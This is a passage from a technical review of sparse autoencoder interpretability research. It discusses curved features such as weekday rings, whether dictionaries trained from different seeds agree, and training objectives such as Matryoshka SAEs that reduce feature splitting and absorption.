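Each doubling of $n$ cuts the error to roughly a quarter, but the error never reaches zero. Any fixed tolerance can be met with a finite number of latents. For example, a worst squared error of 0.01 requires 32 latents on a circle and roughly 400 or more on a sphere. But this number depends on the tolerance, which isn't determined by the network. The list isn't unique either, because rotating all $n$ latents by the same angle gives a different dictionary with the same errors.

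An SAE could avoid this by letting two latents fire at once, since three directions 120° apart can then reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. But with a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, this exact code has a loss of about $2\lambda$, while a code with one active latent has a loss of $\lambda$ plus its average error. The one-latent code therefore has the lower loss once its average error falls below $\lambda$. For $\lambda = 0.01$ this happens at 19 latents, so the training objective favors 19 narrow latents in a sufficiently large SAE, even though three could reconstruct the circle exactly.

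In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) used an L1 penalty to train SAEs on a circle. With 4, 8 and 24 latents, each latent covered its own arc. The loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents grew into the dozens, then levelled off.

### Could a few curves use up a dictionary?

If another latent on a common curve lowers the loss more than a latent for a rare feature, a growing SAE will keep refining the curve and miss the rare feature. Michaud and colleagues worked out when this should happen. In their model, prevalence again follows a power law with exponent $\alpha$, and the loss on a manifold with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha - 1$, the number of different features that the SAE finds grows in proportion to its number of latents, $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the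 number of features found grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/\alpha},$$

and the ratio of features to latents shrinks towards zero. They also simulated a case with $\alpha = 1.5$ in which only the most common feature was a manifold. When $\beta$ was very small, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

The circle calculation gives a rough idea of how likely this problem is. The error on a circle falls as $n^{-2}$, so $\beta = 2$. On a surface with $d$ dimensions it falls as $n^{-2/d}$, so with $\alpha = 1.5$ the problem arises only when the surface has more than four dimensions. Peter and Søgaard measured latent frequencies and found exponents of at most 1.20, in which case the surface would need more than ten dimensions. By this estimate, simple curves such as a ring of dates are unlikely to fill a dictionary. The measured frequencies could be misleading, though,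 if SAEs have already divided some common manifolds among many rare latents.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs have this problem, because nobody knows the true feature frequencies or the shapes of the manifolds. When they changed the shape by letting the points' distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped dividing the manifold into small pieces, and the loss levelled off early. If real manifolds vary in this way, they may cause SAEs little trouble.

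### Days of the week in a circle

The best-known evidence for curved features comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. A two-dimensional plot can show two ordinary features side by side, so they needed a definition that excludes such cases. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or that are never active together, as with breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible because its horizontal coordinate nearly determines its vertical one, and no straight line contains more than two of its points.

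To look for irreducible features, Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of existing GPT-2 SAEs by the similarity of their decoder directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups, they found three rings, which showed the days of the week in order, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for irreducibility. The radius of the rings also varies with intensity, so they may resemble the manifolds that Michaud and colleagues' SAEs did not divide up.

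Two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, use such rings to calculate. Engels and colleagues gave both models 49 prompts about weekdays, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar prompts about months. Mistral answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly. The researchers then moved the starting day's representation to another day's position on the ring and set the rest of that token's activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

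This is strong evidence that the models use the ring, but it does not show that the points between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues offered one piece of evidence that they do. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the gaps between weekdays more thoroughly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved the layer 2 activation at a weekday token around the ring in equal steps. The model's predictions changed little near each day and quickly in between, which suggests seven separate states.

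They also found that positions on the ring shifted with time of day, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. With prompts about the hour of a train, moving halfway to the next day on the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equal move outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore seems to represent time of day, but not as a position between two weekdays.

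Nothing else the researchers tried filled the gaps between days. Prompts that were ambiguous between two days moved the activation towards the centre of the ring but left it near one of the two. In tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday, the activations formed seven clusters after the researchers subtracted the effect of the preceding text.

The days of the week are the standard example of a curved feature, but they give little support to the view that the list of concepts has no end because, as Gupta and colleagues note, they have only seven values. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. They also caution that researchers do not yet know how reliably a region of low sensitivity marks the states that a model uses.

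### Temperatures, colours and years

Bhalla and colleagues studied concepts with a wider range of values, including age, temperature, colour and years, in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for each concept formed a smooth curve or surface. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from one value to the next, the model's answers, such as the words it used to describe a temperature, also changed smoothly.

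A continuous feature should produce smooth answers, but the smoothness may depend on the layer. For weekdays, Gupta and colleagues found a smooth response when they intervened at layer 28, close to the output, and steps when they intervened at layer 2. Repeating the temperature and colour experiments at early layers would show whether those concepts differ from weekdays.

Bhalla and colleagues then asked how SAEs represent these shapes. An SAE can capture a shape with a small, fixed group of latents that together reach every point on it. It can also tile the shape, with each latent covering one region. In tests on artificial data, SAEs captured the shapes best at an intermediate sparsity.

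For the real model, the researchers trained SAEs of five designs with 64 to 256 active latents. They kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance and rebuilt each shape from a growing number of latents, starting with the most useful. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupies. The SAEs had spread each shape over many partly redundant latents, which the researchers call dilution.

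Dilution is a good reason not to read such latents one at a time, but it does not show that their number would grow without limit. The researchers used only two dictionary sizes for each model layer, and the reconstruction results are averages over shapes and SAE designs. The latents for years also look less like tiles than one might expect, because many fired every ten years, following the last digit, while others followed the decade. Ten digits and a set of decades make a finite list, and they resemble the colours and shapes that combine into "blue square" more than arbitrary samples of a curve.

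### How ordinary features can trace a ring

Peng and colleagues reply that curved plots are compatible with atomic features. Their theory does forbid a dictionary from tiling a plane, since any three directions in one plane have a combination that cancels to zero. But features with directions at right angles can still trace a circle if their strengths are correlated. Consider three features with the strengths

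$$z_1 = 1 + \cos\theta, \qquad z_2 = 1 + \cos(\theta - 120°), \qquad z_3 = 1 + \cos(\theta - 240°).$$

None of these is ever negative. As $\theta$ runs from 0° to 360°, the sum $z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + z_3 a_3$ moves around a circle of radius $\sqrt{1.5}$, or about 1.22. The list has only three entries, but together they represent a continuous concept.

To show that real features can do this, Peng and colleagues used their largest dictionary for the Gemini embedding model. They took all 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31" and picked twelve latents related to months. They discarded the decoder directions and plotted only how strongly the twelve latents fired. The plot had a circular structure like that of the full embeddings. Eight colour latents similarly reproduced the arrangement of 374 bright, saturated colours written as hex codes, the six-digit codes that web pages use. These latents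 also fired on text and paintings with the matching colours, so they respond to more than hex codes.

The plots show that a few latents are enough to reproduce these shapes, but not that the latents are atomic. Twelve latents that tiled a continuous ring of dates would also fade into one another at the edges, and a plot of their strengths would look much the same. Peng and colleagues also chose the latents and filtered the colours by exploring the data, which makes it easier to get a good-looking plot.

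The two accounts predict different results for larger dictionaries. If the ring is made up of twelve month features, a larger SAE that lets enough latents fire should keep those twelve and use its new latents for something else. If the ring is continuous, larger SAEs should keep adding latents to it, each covering a shorter stretch of the calendar. Peng and colleagues report the date and colour plots only for their largest dictionary, so the plots do not test either prediction.

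Counting latents would not be enough to show that a feature is continuous, because a narrow latent for 25 December may well correspond to a real feature. The tests that Gupta and colleagues ran on weekdays would help. For colour, researchers could check whether ordinary inputs produce activations between the points that two neighbouring latents represent best. They could then move an activation into such a gap in an early layer and see whether the model behaves as it does when the input mentions an intermediate colour. If its behaviour changed smoothly across the gap and the number of latents kept growing, that would be strong evidence for a continuous feature.

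Discrete states would not be enough to establish the atomic theory either. Seven weekday directions in a single plane overlap too much to be seven atoms. For the theory to hold, the days would have to differ outside the plane as well, or a smaller set of features would have to combine at different strengths to give each day.

### Listing whole shapes

Even if some features are continuous, the list could be finite if each entry were a whole shape. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, built dictionaries of this kind, called block-sparse featurizers. Each item is a block of $b$ directions, which together span a small subspace:

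$$x \approx \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

$D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, $z_g$ is a list of $b$ coordinates, and $S$ is the small set of active blocks. The length of $z_g$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and the coordinates specify its value. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) gives the example of a whole colour circle that switches on as one item.

Blocks remove the incentive to tile, because the sparsity constraint limits the number of active blocks, however many coordinates each one uses. They also remove the ambiguity in the circle calculation. Rotating the directions inside a block changes the coordinates but not the subspace, so all the rotated versions count as one entry.

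Fel and colleagues found that, on artificial data made from known shapes, the best-matching block recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, while a Top-K SAE recovered about 53%. They also revisited InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network with a well-known family of neurons that detect curves. Each of these neurons responds to a narrow range of orientations, as does each SAE latent. A single block covered all orientations, which suggests that the separate curve detectors were fragments of one feature.

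They also compared how many bits it takes to describe an activation. Part of the cost is naming the active items. Choosing 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes

$$\log_2 \binom{1000}{10} \approx 78 \text{ bits}.$$

If each block has three directions, naming the same 30 directions individually out of 3,000 takes about 239 bits. The block code still has to include its coordinates and any remaining error. For the type of block they studied most, Fel and colleagues found that blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest total descriptions of DINOv3, a large image model. When they allowed up to 16 dimensions, the average block still used only about three.

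A list of shapes therefore seems to describe image models better than a list of directions does. It is unclear whether that list is finite, because reconstruction kept improving as Fel and colleagues added blocks, with no sign of a size at which the list was complete. Blocks could also combine concepts that often occur together, for the same reason that latents do, and a block does not necessarily have one clear meaning. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) reports more coherent groups, such as one for baseball gloves, when training includes guidance about objects.

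A finite list of shapes would also take longer to read than its number of entries suggests, because a single entry can cover a continuous range of values. In DINOv3, for example, one block tracks how much sunlight reaches an object, across twelve 3D models and every position of the sun that the researchers tried. Someone would have to look across that range to know what the block represents.

Most of this evidence comes from images. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would fit language poorly, because the structure of language may be hierarchical or change over the course of a text. If they are right, a finite list for a language model would need a different kind of entry, and nobody has yet established what kind.

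## Whether separately trained dictionaries find the same features

SAE training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the random seed. Two SAEs can be trained on the same activations with the same loss and differ only in their seeds. If the network has a privileged list of features and training recovers it, both dictionaries should contain the same latents, though in a different order. If a concept is continuous, such as one represented as a circle, the dictionaries can differ and be equally good, because rotating all its latents around the circle leaves the error unchanged. The recovery principle of Peng and colleagues predicts that the dictionaries will agree on common features and disagree on rare ones.

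### Pairing the latents of two SAEs

Leask and colleagues found that GPT-2 SAEs of the same size share 94% of their latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained larger dictionaries with a different design and found far less agreement.

The Hungarian algorithm pairs each latent in one SAE with exactly one latent in the other, so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. It was run once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared only if it gets the same partner in both runs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

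By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M, a small open language model, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents for Meta's Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Comparing each latent with its nearest neighbour, instead of matching latents one to one, gave almost the same result, so the one-to-one rule doesn't explain the low figures. Most pairs were either very similar or nearly unrelated.

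Some latents without a close match have clear meanings. One latent in the first Pythia SAE responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given that description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the latent from other passages 86.5% of the time. Its assigned partner in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to single characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second SAE would probably have missed the citation feature.

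Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no partner in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

According to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so some of the similarity between them may come from their shared starting point.

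### Rare latents and large dictionaries

Agreement depends strongly on how often a latent fires. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained Top-K SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and paired their decoder directions.

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity to partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
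| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Paulo and Belrose found a similar pattern with exceptions, since a significant number of their unmatched latents fired quite often.

Larger dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their latents. In the embedding dictionaries of Peng and colleagues, the fraction that matched across seeds fell from 92% at 512 latents to 87% at 4,096 and 55% at 32,768. Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend and concluded that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow. However, the number of matching latents in the embedding dictionaries rose from about 470 to about 18,000. The recovery principle predicts this rise if larger dictionaries add latents for ever rarer features, and the falling percentage alone does not contradict the principle.

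The most detailed measurements come from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 Top-K SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent had a counterpart in the other runs, again with a threshold of 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

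The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and many responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them from the reconstruction had little effect on GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. So the latents that matter for average performance mostly recur across runs. This doesn't show that a latent for a rare but important concept would also recur, because a latent that seldom fires has little influence on an average.

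Allowing more active latents reduced agreement between dictionaries. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, the unstable share rose from 5% with 32 active latents to 12% with 80, and Paulo and Belrose saw a similar decline in overlap. Peng and colleagues had found that allowing more active latents prevented a general latent from losing its cases to narrower ones, so a setting that reduces splitting can make the dictionary less reproducible.

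### The case for measuring consistency

Song and colleagues think that disagreement is less inevitable than these results suggest. They want researchers to report the consistency of an SAE across seeds as routinely as its reconstruction error. Their measure is the average similarity of the best one-to-one pairing:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{M}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|\cos\big(w_i, w'_{\pi(i)}\big)\right|$$

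Here $w_i$ and $w'_i$ are the decoder directions of the two SAEs, and $\pi$ is a way of pairing them.

Their theoretical argument adapts an existing theorem that resembles Peng and colleagues' result for dictionaries of equal size. Under a similar condition on the directions, and with enough suitable inputs, two dictionaries that reconstruct the activations exactly with at most $k$ active latents must be identical apart from order and scale. The theorem uses $k\binom{M}{k}^2$ inputs, about $10^{200}$ for $M = 16{,}384$ latents with $k = 32$ active, and real SAEs never reconstruct activations exactly. The theorem therefore shows why agreement is possible but does not guarantee it in practice.

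Artificial data gave clearer evidence. When the data had 16 true features and the SAEs had 16 latents, a Top-K SAE reached a similarity of 0.97 with the true features, while a standard ReLU SAE reached 0.63. Song and colleagues then tested Top-K SAEs with more or fewer latents than true features.

| True features | Latents | Similarity to the true list | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
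| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the first row, each SAE finds nearly the whole true list, but the runs still differ because they use the 80 spare latents in different ways. Low agreement is therefore poor evidence that a network has no definite list, since it may only mean that the dictionary is the wrong size.

For the Pythia model, the Top-K SAEs reached an average similarity of about 0.80. The gap between this and Paulo and Belrose's 42% is smaller than it appears, because the 42% is the share of features that counted as shared, not an average. If half of all pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the other half 0.50, the average would be 0.73, but only half would count as shared. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half the size and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

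The cosine similarity of paired latents tracks how similar their meanings are. A language model compared automatically written descriptions of the paired latents and rated their similarity from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58, which made up 83% of the total, scored 8.3 on average. The pairs with the lowest cosine similarity scored 1.7.

The results conflict on which design is more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than Top-K SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia, where their ReLU SAE had many rarely active latents that matched poorly and lowered the average. Gerasimov and colleagues' results on GPT-2 support Paulo and Belrose. With just over 60 active latents, 81% of the latents in the ReLU SAEs were stable, compared with 52% in the Top-K SAEs. But the ReLU SAEs explained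 only 83% of the variance in the activations, while the Top-K SAEs explained 89%.

### Direction, activation and effect

These studies mostly compare directions, but two latents could also count as the same feature if they fire on the same inputs or have the same effect on the model. Suvorikova and colleagues define a similarity for each. If one latent has activation $f_j(x)$ and direction $w_j$, and the other has activation $g_k(x)$ and direction $u_k$, with both directions of length 1, the first two are

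$$s_{dec} = w_j \cdot u_k, \qquad s_{act} = \frac{E[f_j\, g_k]}{\sqrt{E[f_j^2]\,E[g_k^2]}},$$

where $E$ is the average over inputs. The third, causal similarity, compares the changes in the model's output that result from removing each latent's contribution.

Comparing latents by direction and by activation can give opposite results. Suppose that both SAEs represent a single direction with two latents, one for inputs that contain digits and one for all other inputs. The digit latent in the first SAE and the non-digit latent in the second have identical directions but never fire together. Now suppose that two features always occur together with equal strength and that both SAEs have a latent for each. The first feature's latent in one SAE always fires with the second feature's latent in the other, even if their directions are at right angles.

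Causal similarity depends on both quantities. If the rest of the model were linear, represented by a matrix $J$, it would be

$$s_{causal} = s_{act} \times \cos(J w_j, J u_k).$$

Latents that rarely fire together therefore cannot have a high causal similarity, however close their directions are. Two latents with directions at right angles can have the same effect if they always fire together and later layers turn both directions into the same output.

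SAEs with similar directions can still activate different latents on the same token. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports an average direction similarity of 0.81 between Top-K SAEs for Pythia-160M, each with 4,096 latents, 40 of which are active on a token. After matching the two dictionaries, only about 23 of those 40 were the same in both (on average, 40% of all the latents that either SAE activated). The paper also proves that, for some dictionaries, two SAEs with identical directions can activate different latents and still be equally accurate. Two people could therefore agree on the list of features but disagree about which ones are present in a text.

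### Representing splits and absorption

One-to-one matching suits latents that correspond exactly. If one SAE has a single latent for words that start with "L" and the other has separate latents for lowercase and capital "L", only one of the two separate latents can be matched to the single one. Suvorikova and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing each latent's match among several latents in the other SAE.

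The researchers give latent $j$ a weight equal to its average squared activation, $E[f_j^2]$, and scale the weights in each SAE to add up to 1. A transport plan is a table that specifies how much of each latent's weight goes to each latent in the other SAE. The entries for each latent, in either SAE, must add up to that latent's weight. Moving weight between two latents has a cost of $2(1 - s_{act})$ per unit, which is 0 if their activations are proportional and 2 if they never fire together. The best plan has the lowest total cost. They also add a small penalty that spreads the weight out and makes the plan easier to compute.

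If lowercase words account for 80% of the single "L" latent's weight, the plan assigns 80% of that weight to the lowercase latent and 20% to the capital one. Their activation similarities to the single latent are $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 0.89, and $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 0.45. The capital latent would look like a poor match on its own, but the plan matches it to a fifth of the original.

The earlier example of "short" shows how the plan represents absorption. In the faithful SAE, the two latents have average squared activations of 0.25 and 0.05, which are the frequencies of their features. In the absorbed SAE, they have 0.20 and 0.10, because the "short" latent fires at 1.41. After scaling, the cheapest plan is:

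| Latent in the faithful SAE | Weight | Sent to "starts with S" in the absorbed SAE | Sent to "short" in the absorbed SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| "short" | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |

The faithful latent for "starts with S" sends a fifth of its weight to "short", which is exactly the share of cases that the absorbed latent misses. Comparing directions would not have detected this. The shares match exactly only when the comparison is limited to these four latents, because in a full dictionary many others could also take some of that weight.

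Suvorikova and colleagues applied the method to Top-K SAEs for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and two tiny models trained on children's stories, TinyStories-1M and TinyStories-33M. In TinyStories-1M, two latents from different seeds responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On texts about families, 99% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's weight. They would get almost the same label, even though the second latent also covers much that the first does not.

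The amount of disagreement can depend on the subject of the text. Across five TinyStories-1M SAEs, average disagreement was 2.6% higher on texts about families than on texts about animals. For the other three models, with ten seeds each and 3,072 latents, the data were consistent with no difference. In those three models, weak or rare latents with 10% of the total weight accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement, while the strongest latents, with half of the weight, accounted for only 16% to 29%. These shares do not depend on matching directions, so they independently support the finding that SAEs agree best on their most heavily used latents.

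### Poor training or no preferred solution

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local minima of the loss, which are solutions that no small change improves. The random seed influences which one training reaches. Paulo and Belrose also conclude that an SAE's latents are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a universal list of features. The existence of many local minima does not establish that conclusion, because one solution could be better than all the others even if ordinary training fails to find it.

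If so, better training should make separate runs agree more, and to some extent it does. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap increased with training time. *Aligned Training* (2026) improved agreement in both ReLU and Top-K SAEs by tying each latent's encoder direction to its decoder direction.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaced the ordinary encoder, which estimates the code in a single step, with a method that searches for a good code for each input separately before updating the dictionary. The method also penalizes similar latents that are active together. On artificial data, it recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings tested, including some in which ordinary SAEs failed. Across all the methods and settings, the correlation between agreement across runs and recovery of the true directions was 0.90.

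Direction similarity averaged 0.84 across two image models and two small language models, 18% higher than the average of six other SAE designs but only about 2% higher than the best of them. Choi and colleagues suggest that real activations may contain more concepts, with more uneven frequencies, or may not be sparse sums of directions at all.

Other results suggest that better training will not be enough to make separately trained dictionaries find the same features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after ten billion training tokens. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* tested an encoder that refines its code over several steps. On artificial data with randomly chosen directions, this raised the similarity between runs from 0.93 to 0.999. On Pythia-160M, it reduced the reconstruction error by 17%, but the similarity fell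 from 0.86 to 0.80. The paper attributes this drop to the difficulty of training the encoder. It could also be that many different dictionaries are about equally good.

High agreement between runs would not prove that a list of features is correct. Principal component analysis normally returns the same directions on every run, whether or not the network uses them. Archetypal SAEs, one of the earlier remedies that Choi and colleagues discuss, require every direction to be a weighted average of real activations. This constraint can make runs agree simply by narrowing the range of possible directions.

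Dictionaries that agree across seeds can still disagree across sizes. With Choi and colleagues' method, one latent for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponded to six latents in a dictionary four times as large, for features such as fur, tails and puppies. The larger dictionary could also have four times as many latents active. The broad concept split even though the larger dictionary's latents were reproducible across seeds.

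### Different latents in the same region

Gerasimov and colleagues offer an explanation for some of the disagreement. A few directions that contain most of the variation in one run's unstable latents also describe the unstable latents of other runs well, so the runs seem to find the same region of activation space but divide it differently. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly notes that groups of related latents may be more consistent than individual ones.

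Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this could happen in principle by making artificial activations from 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features each had their own direction, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs found roughly the right region.

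The artificial data did have a definite list of features, so dictionaries can disagree in this way even when such a list exists. But that list would violate the atomic theory, which does not allow so many directions in one plane. The comparison with GPT-2 is also loose, because GPT-2's unstable latents effectively occupy about 60% of the 768 available dimensions, far more than the two in a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that all unstable latents arise in this way.

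They also trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Very few latents were stable, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. This is good evidence that the stable latents in the trained model reflect something it learned, rather than just an artifact of the SAE method. It supports a shared core of features but doesn't show what the remaining latents represent.

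### An experiment to separate the explanations

One test would be to train many SAEs of the same size and sparsity, reduce each one's loss as far as possible, and check whether the runs with the lowest loss are the most similar to one another. If their similarity approached 1 as the loss approached its minimum, the remaining disagreement would be due to imperfect training. If very different dictionaries reached the same lowest loss, the training objective would have more than one best solution.

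Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, built a new SAE from those most likely to reappear, and trained it briefly. The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. But training moved some latents towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that the most reproducible dictionary differs slightly from the one that minimises the loss.

Even an exact tie would concern only the SAE's objective. As Apollo Research's examples showed, later layers may use particular directions that an SAE trained on activations cannot identify, so the second step would have to test the network itself. Researchers could take a region that two runs divide differently and move the activations by equal amounts along the first run's directions, the second run's directions and random directions in the same region. They would record how the model's output changes in each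 case. They would also need to try the test on a network with known features to check that it can detect them.

If the model responded distinctively to certain directions, and these were the same whichever dictionary the researchers started from, that would be evidence for a definitive list that SAE training had missed. If it responded the same way to every rotation of the directions, no list of directions for that region would be uniquely correct. None of these studies ran this test on the latents that differed between their SAEs.

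## Whether better training removes splitting and absorption

Splitting, absorption and compound latents all lower the loss of an ordinary SAE, so they may come from the training objective rather than the network. If they do, a different objective should reduce them without any change to the network. Several groups have designed such objectives since 2025. If a fault disappears when the SAE is trained with a different objective, it is poor evidence that the network has no fixed list of features.

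### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and train several dictionaries at once. Each dictionary consists of the first $m$ latents and has to reconstruct the activations without help from the later ones:

$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $M$ is the set of dictionary sizes, which were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 for Gemma-2-2B. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, while more than half of the latents contribute only to the one that uses the full dictionary. BatchTopK controls sparsity by keeping only the strongest activations in a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active latents varies between tokens but has a fixed average.

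The example of "short" shows why absorption no longer lowers the training loss. Suppose the smaller dictionary has only the parent's latent ("starts with S") and the larger one also has the child's ("short"). As before, the parent appears alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in 5%.

| Code | Error, parent's latent only | Error, both latents | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 |
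| Absorbed | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |

An ordinary SAE's loss depends only on the last two columns, where the absorbed code is better. The Matryoshka loss also includes the first error column. When the word is "short", the absorbed parent latent is inactive, so the smaller dictionary misses both features instead of one. If each active latent adds a penalty of $\lambda$, absorption reduces the penalty by $0.05\lambda$ and increases the error by 0.05, so it lowers the Matryoshka loss only if $\lambda$ is greater than 1. It lowers an ordinary SAE's loss at any $\lambda$ above zero.

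This protection depends on the dictionary sizes. If the latents for "starts with S" and "short" are both among the first 2,048, the absorbed code reconstructs perfectly at every size and is again sparser. The same problem arises with the coloured shapes. If the smallest dictionary has six latents, it has to use colours and shapes, because six combinations would leave three of the nine inputs without a latent, but if it has nine, it can hold every combination.

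Even so, the measured gains are large. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent that fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a latent for female names that had no such gaps.

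At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE of the same size. The Matryoshka SAE needed about one latent per first letter, and the ordinary SAE needed about three. However, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the ordinary SAE, and took about 50% longer to train. Most of the Matryoshka SAE's benchmark scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other designs often got worse.

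Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the faults are "artifacts of myopic training objectives" rather than fundamental limits. Bussmann also co-wrote Leask and colleagues' earlier paper on canonical units. The two positions are compatible because that paper left open whether other methods could find such units.

### Hedging, the opposite fault

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features mixes correlated features together, as in the "pet" latent that also contained some "cat" and "dog". This hedging gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower. It comes from the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity.

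In the "short" example, suppose an SAE has one latent for the pair and no bias terms. If the latent's direction is $w_1$ ("starts with S"), the average error is 0.05. The best direction is about $w_1 + 0.24\,w_2$, which lowers the average error to 0.038. The latent then adds a small "short" component to every word that starts with S, which slightly increases the error on most of those words but reduces it on "short".

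A Matryoshka SAE contains narrow dictionaries, so its training objective can reward hedging. With the two nested dictionaries in the table above, the best parent direction is about $w_1 + 0.12\,w_2$. This gives a combined error of 0.044, compared with 0.05 for the faithful code, with the same number of active latents. The Matryoshka objective therefore removes the reward for absorption but still doesn't favour the faithful code.

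Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso suggest adjusting the weights of the nested reconstructions to balance the two faults. In this example, giving the smaller dictionary a quarter of the weight reduces the trace of "short" from 0.12 to 0.05. But absorption then lowers the loss whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 0.25, whereas before $\lambda$ had to exceed 1. No weight removes both faults completely, and the best compromise depends on how often the features occur together, which nobody knows for a real model.

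### How many latents should be active

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value and that researchers have been wrong to treat it as a free choice. If L0 is too low, the SAE mixes correlated features so that one latent can represent several. If L0 is too high, the SAE finds other solutions that also mix features.

The "short" example shows the effect of an L0 that is too low. If only one latent may be active, the faithful pair of latents leaves an error of 1 whenever both features are present, while the absorbed pair leaves none. A wrong dictionary can therefore beat the right one on the usual test, which compares reconstruction at equal sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure, based on the decoder directions, that finds the correct L0 on artificial data. In language models, the L0 it selects is also the one at which sparse probes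 perform best. By this measure, most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

This agrees with Peng and colleagues' finding that splitting disappeared when they allowed more active latents. However, a real model may have no single correct L0, since the best L0 for detecting first letters differed from letter to letter. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) also found that, on artificial data with known features, the latents' directions stayed accurate at high L0, but in most designs the accuracy of their firing peaked and then declined as L0 rose. Someone who reads a latent's activations needs its firing to be accurate as well as its direction.

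### Building in a tree

The SAE in *Tree SAE* assigns most latents a parent and lets a child fire only when its parent does:

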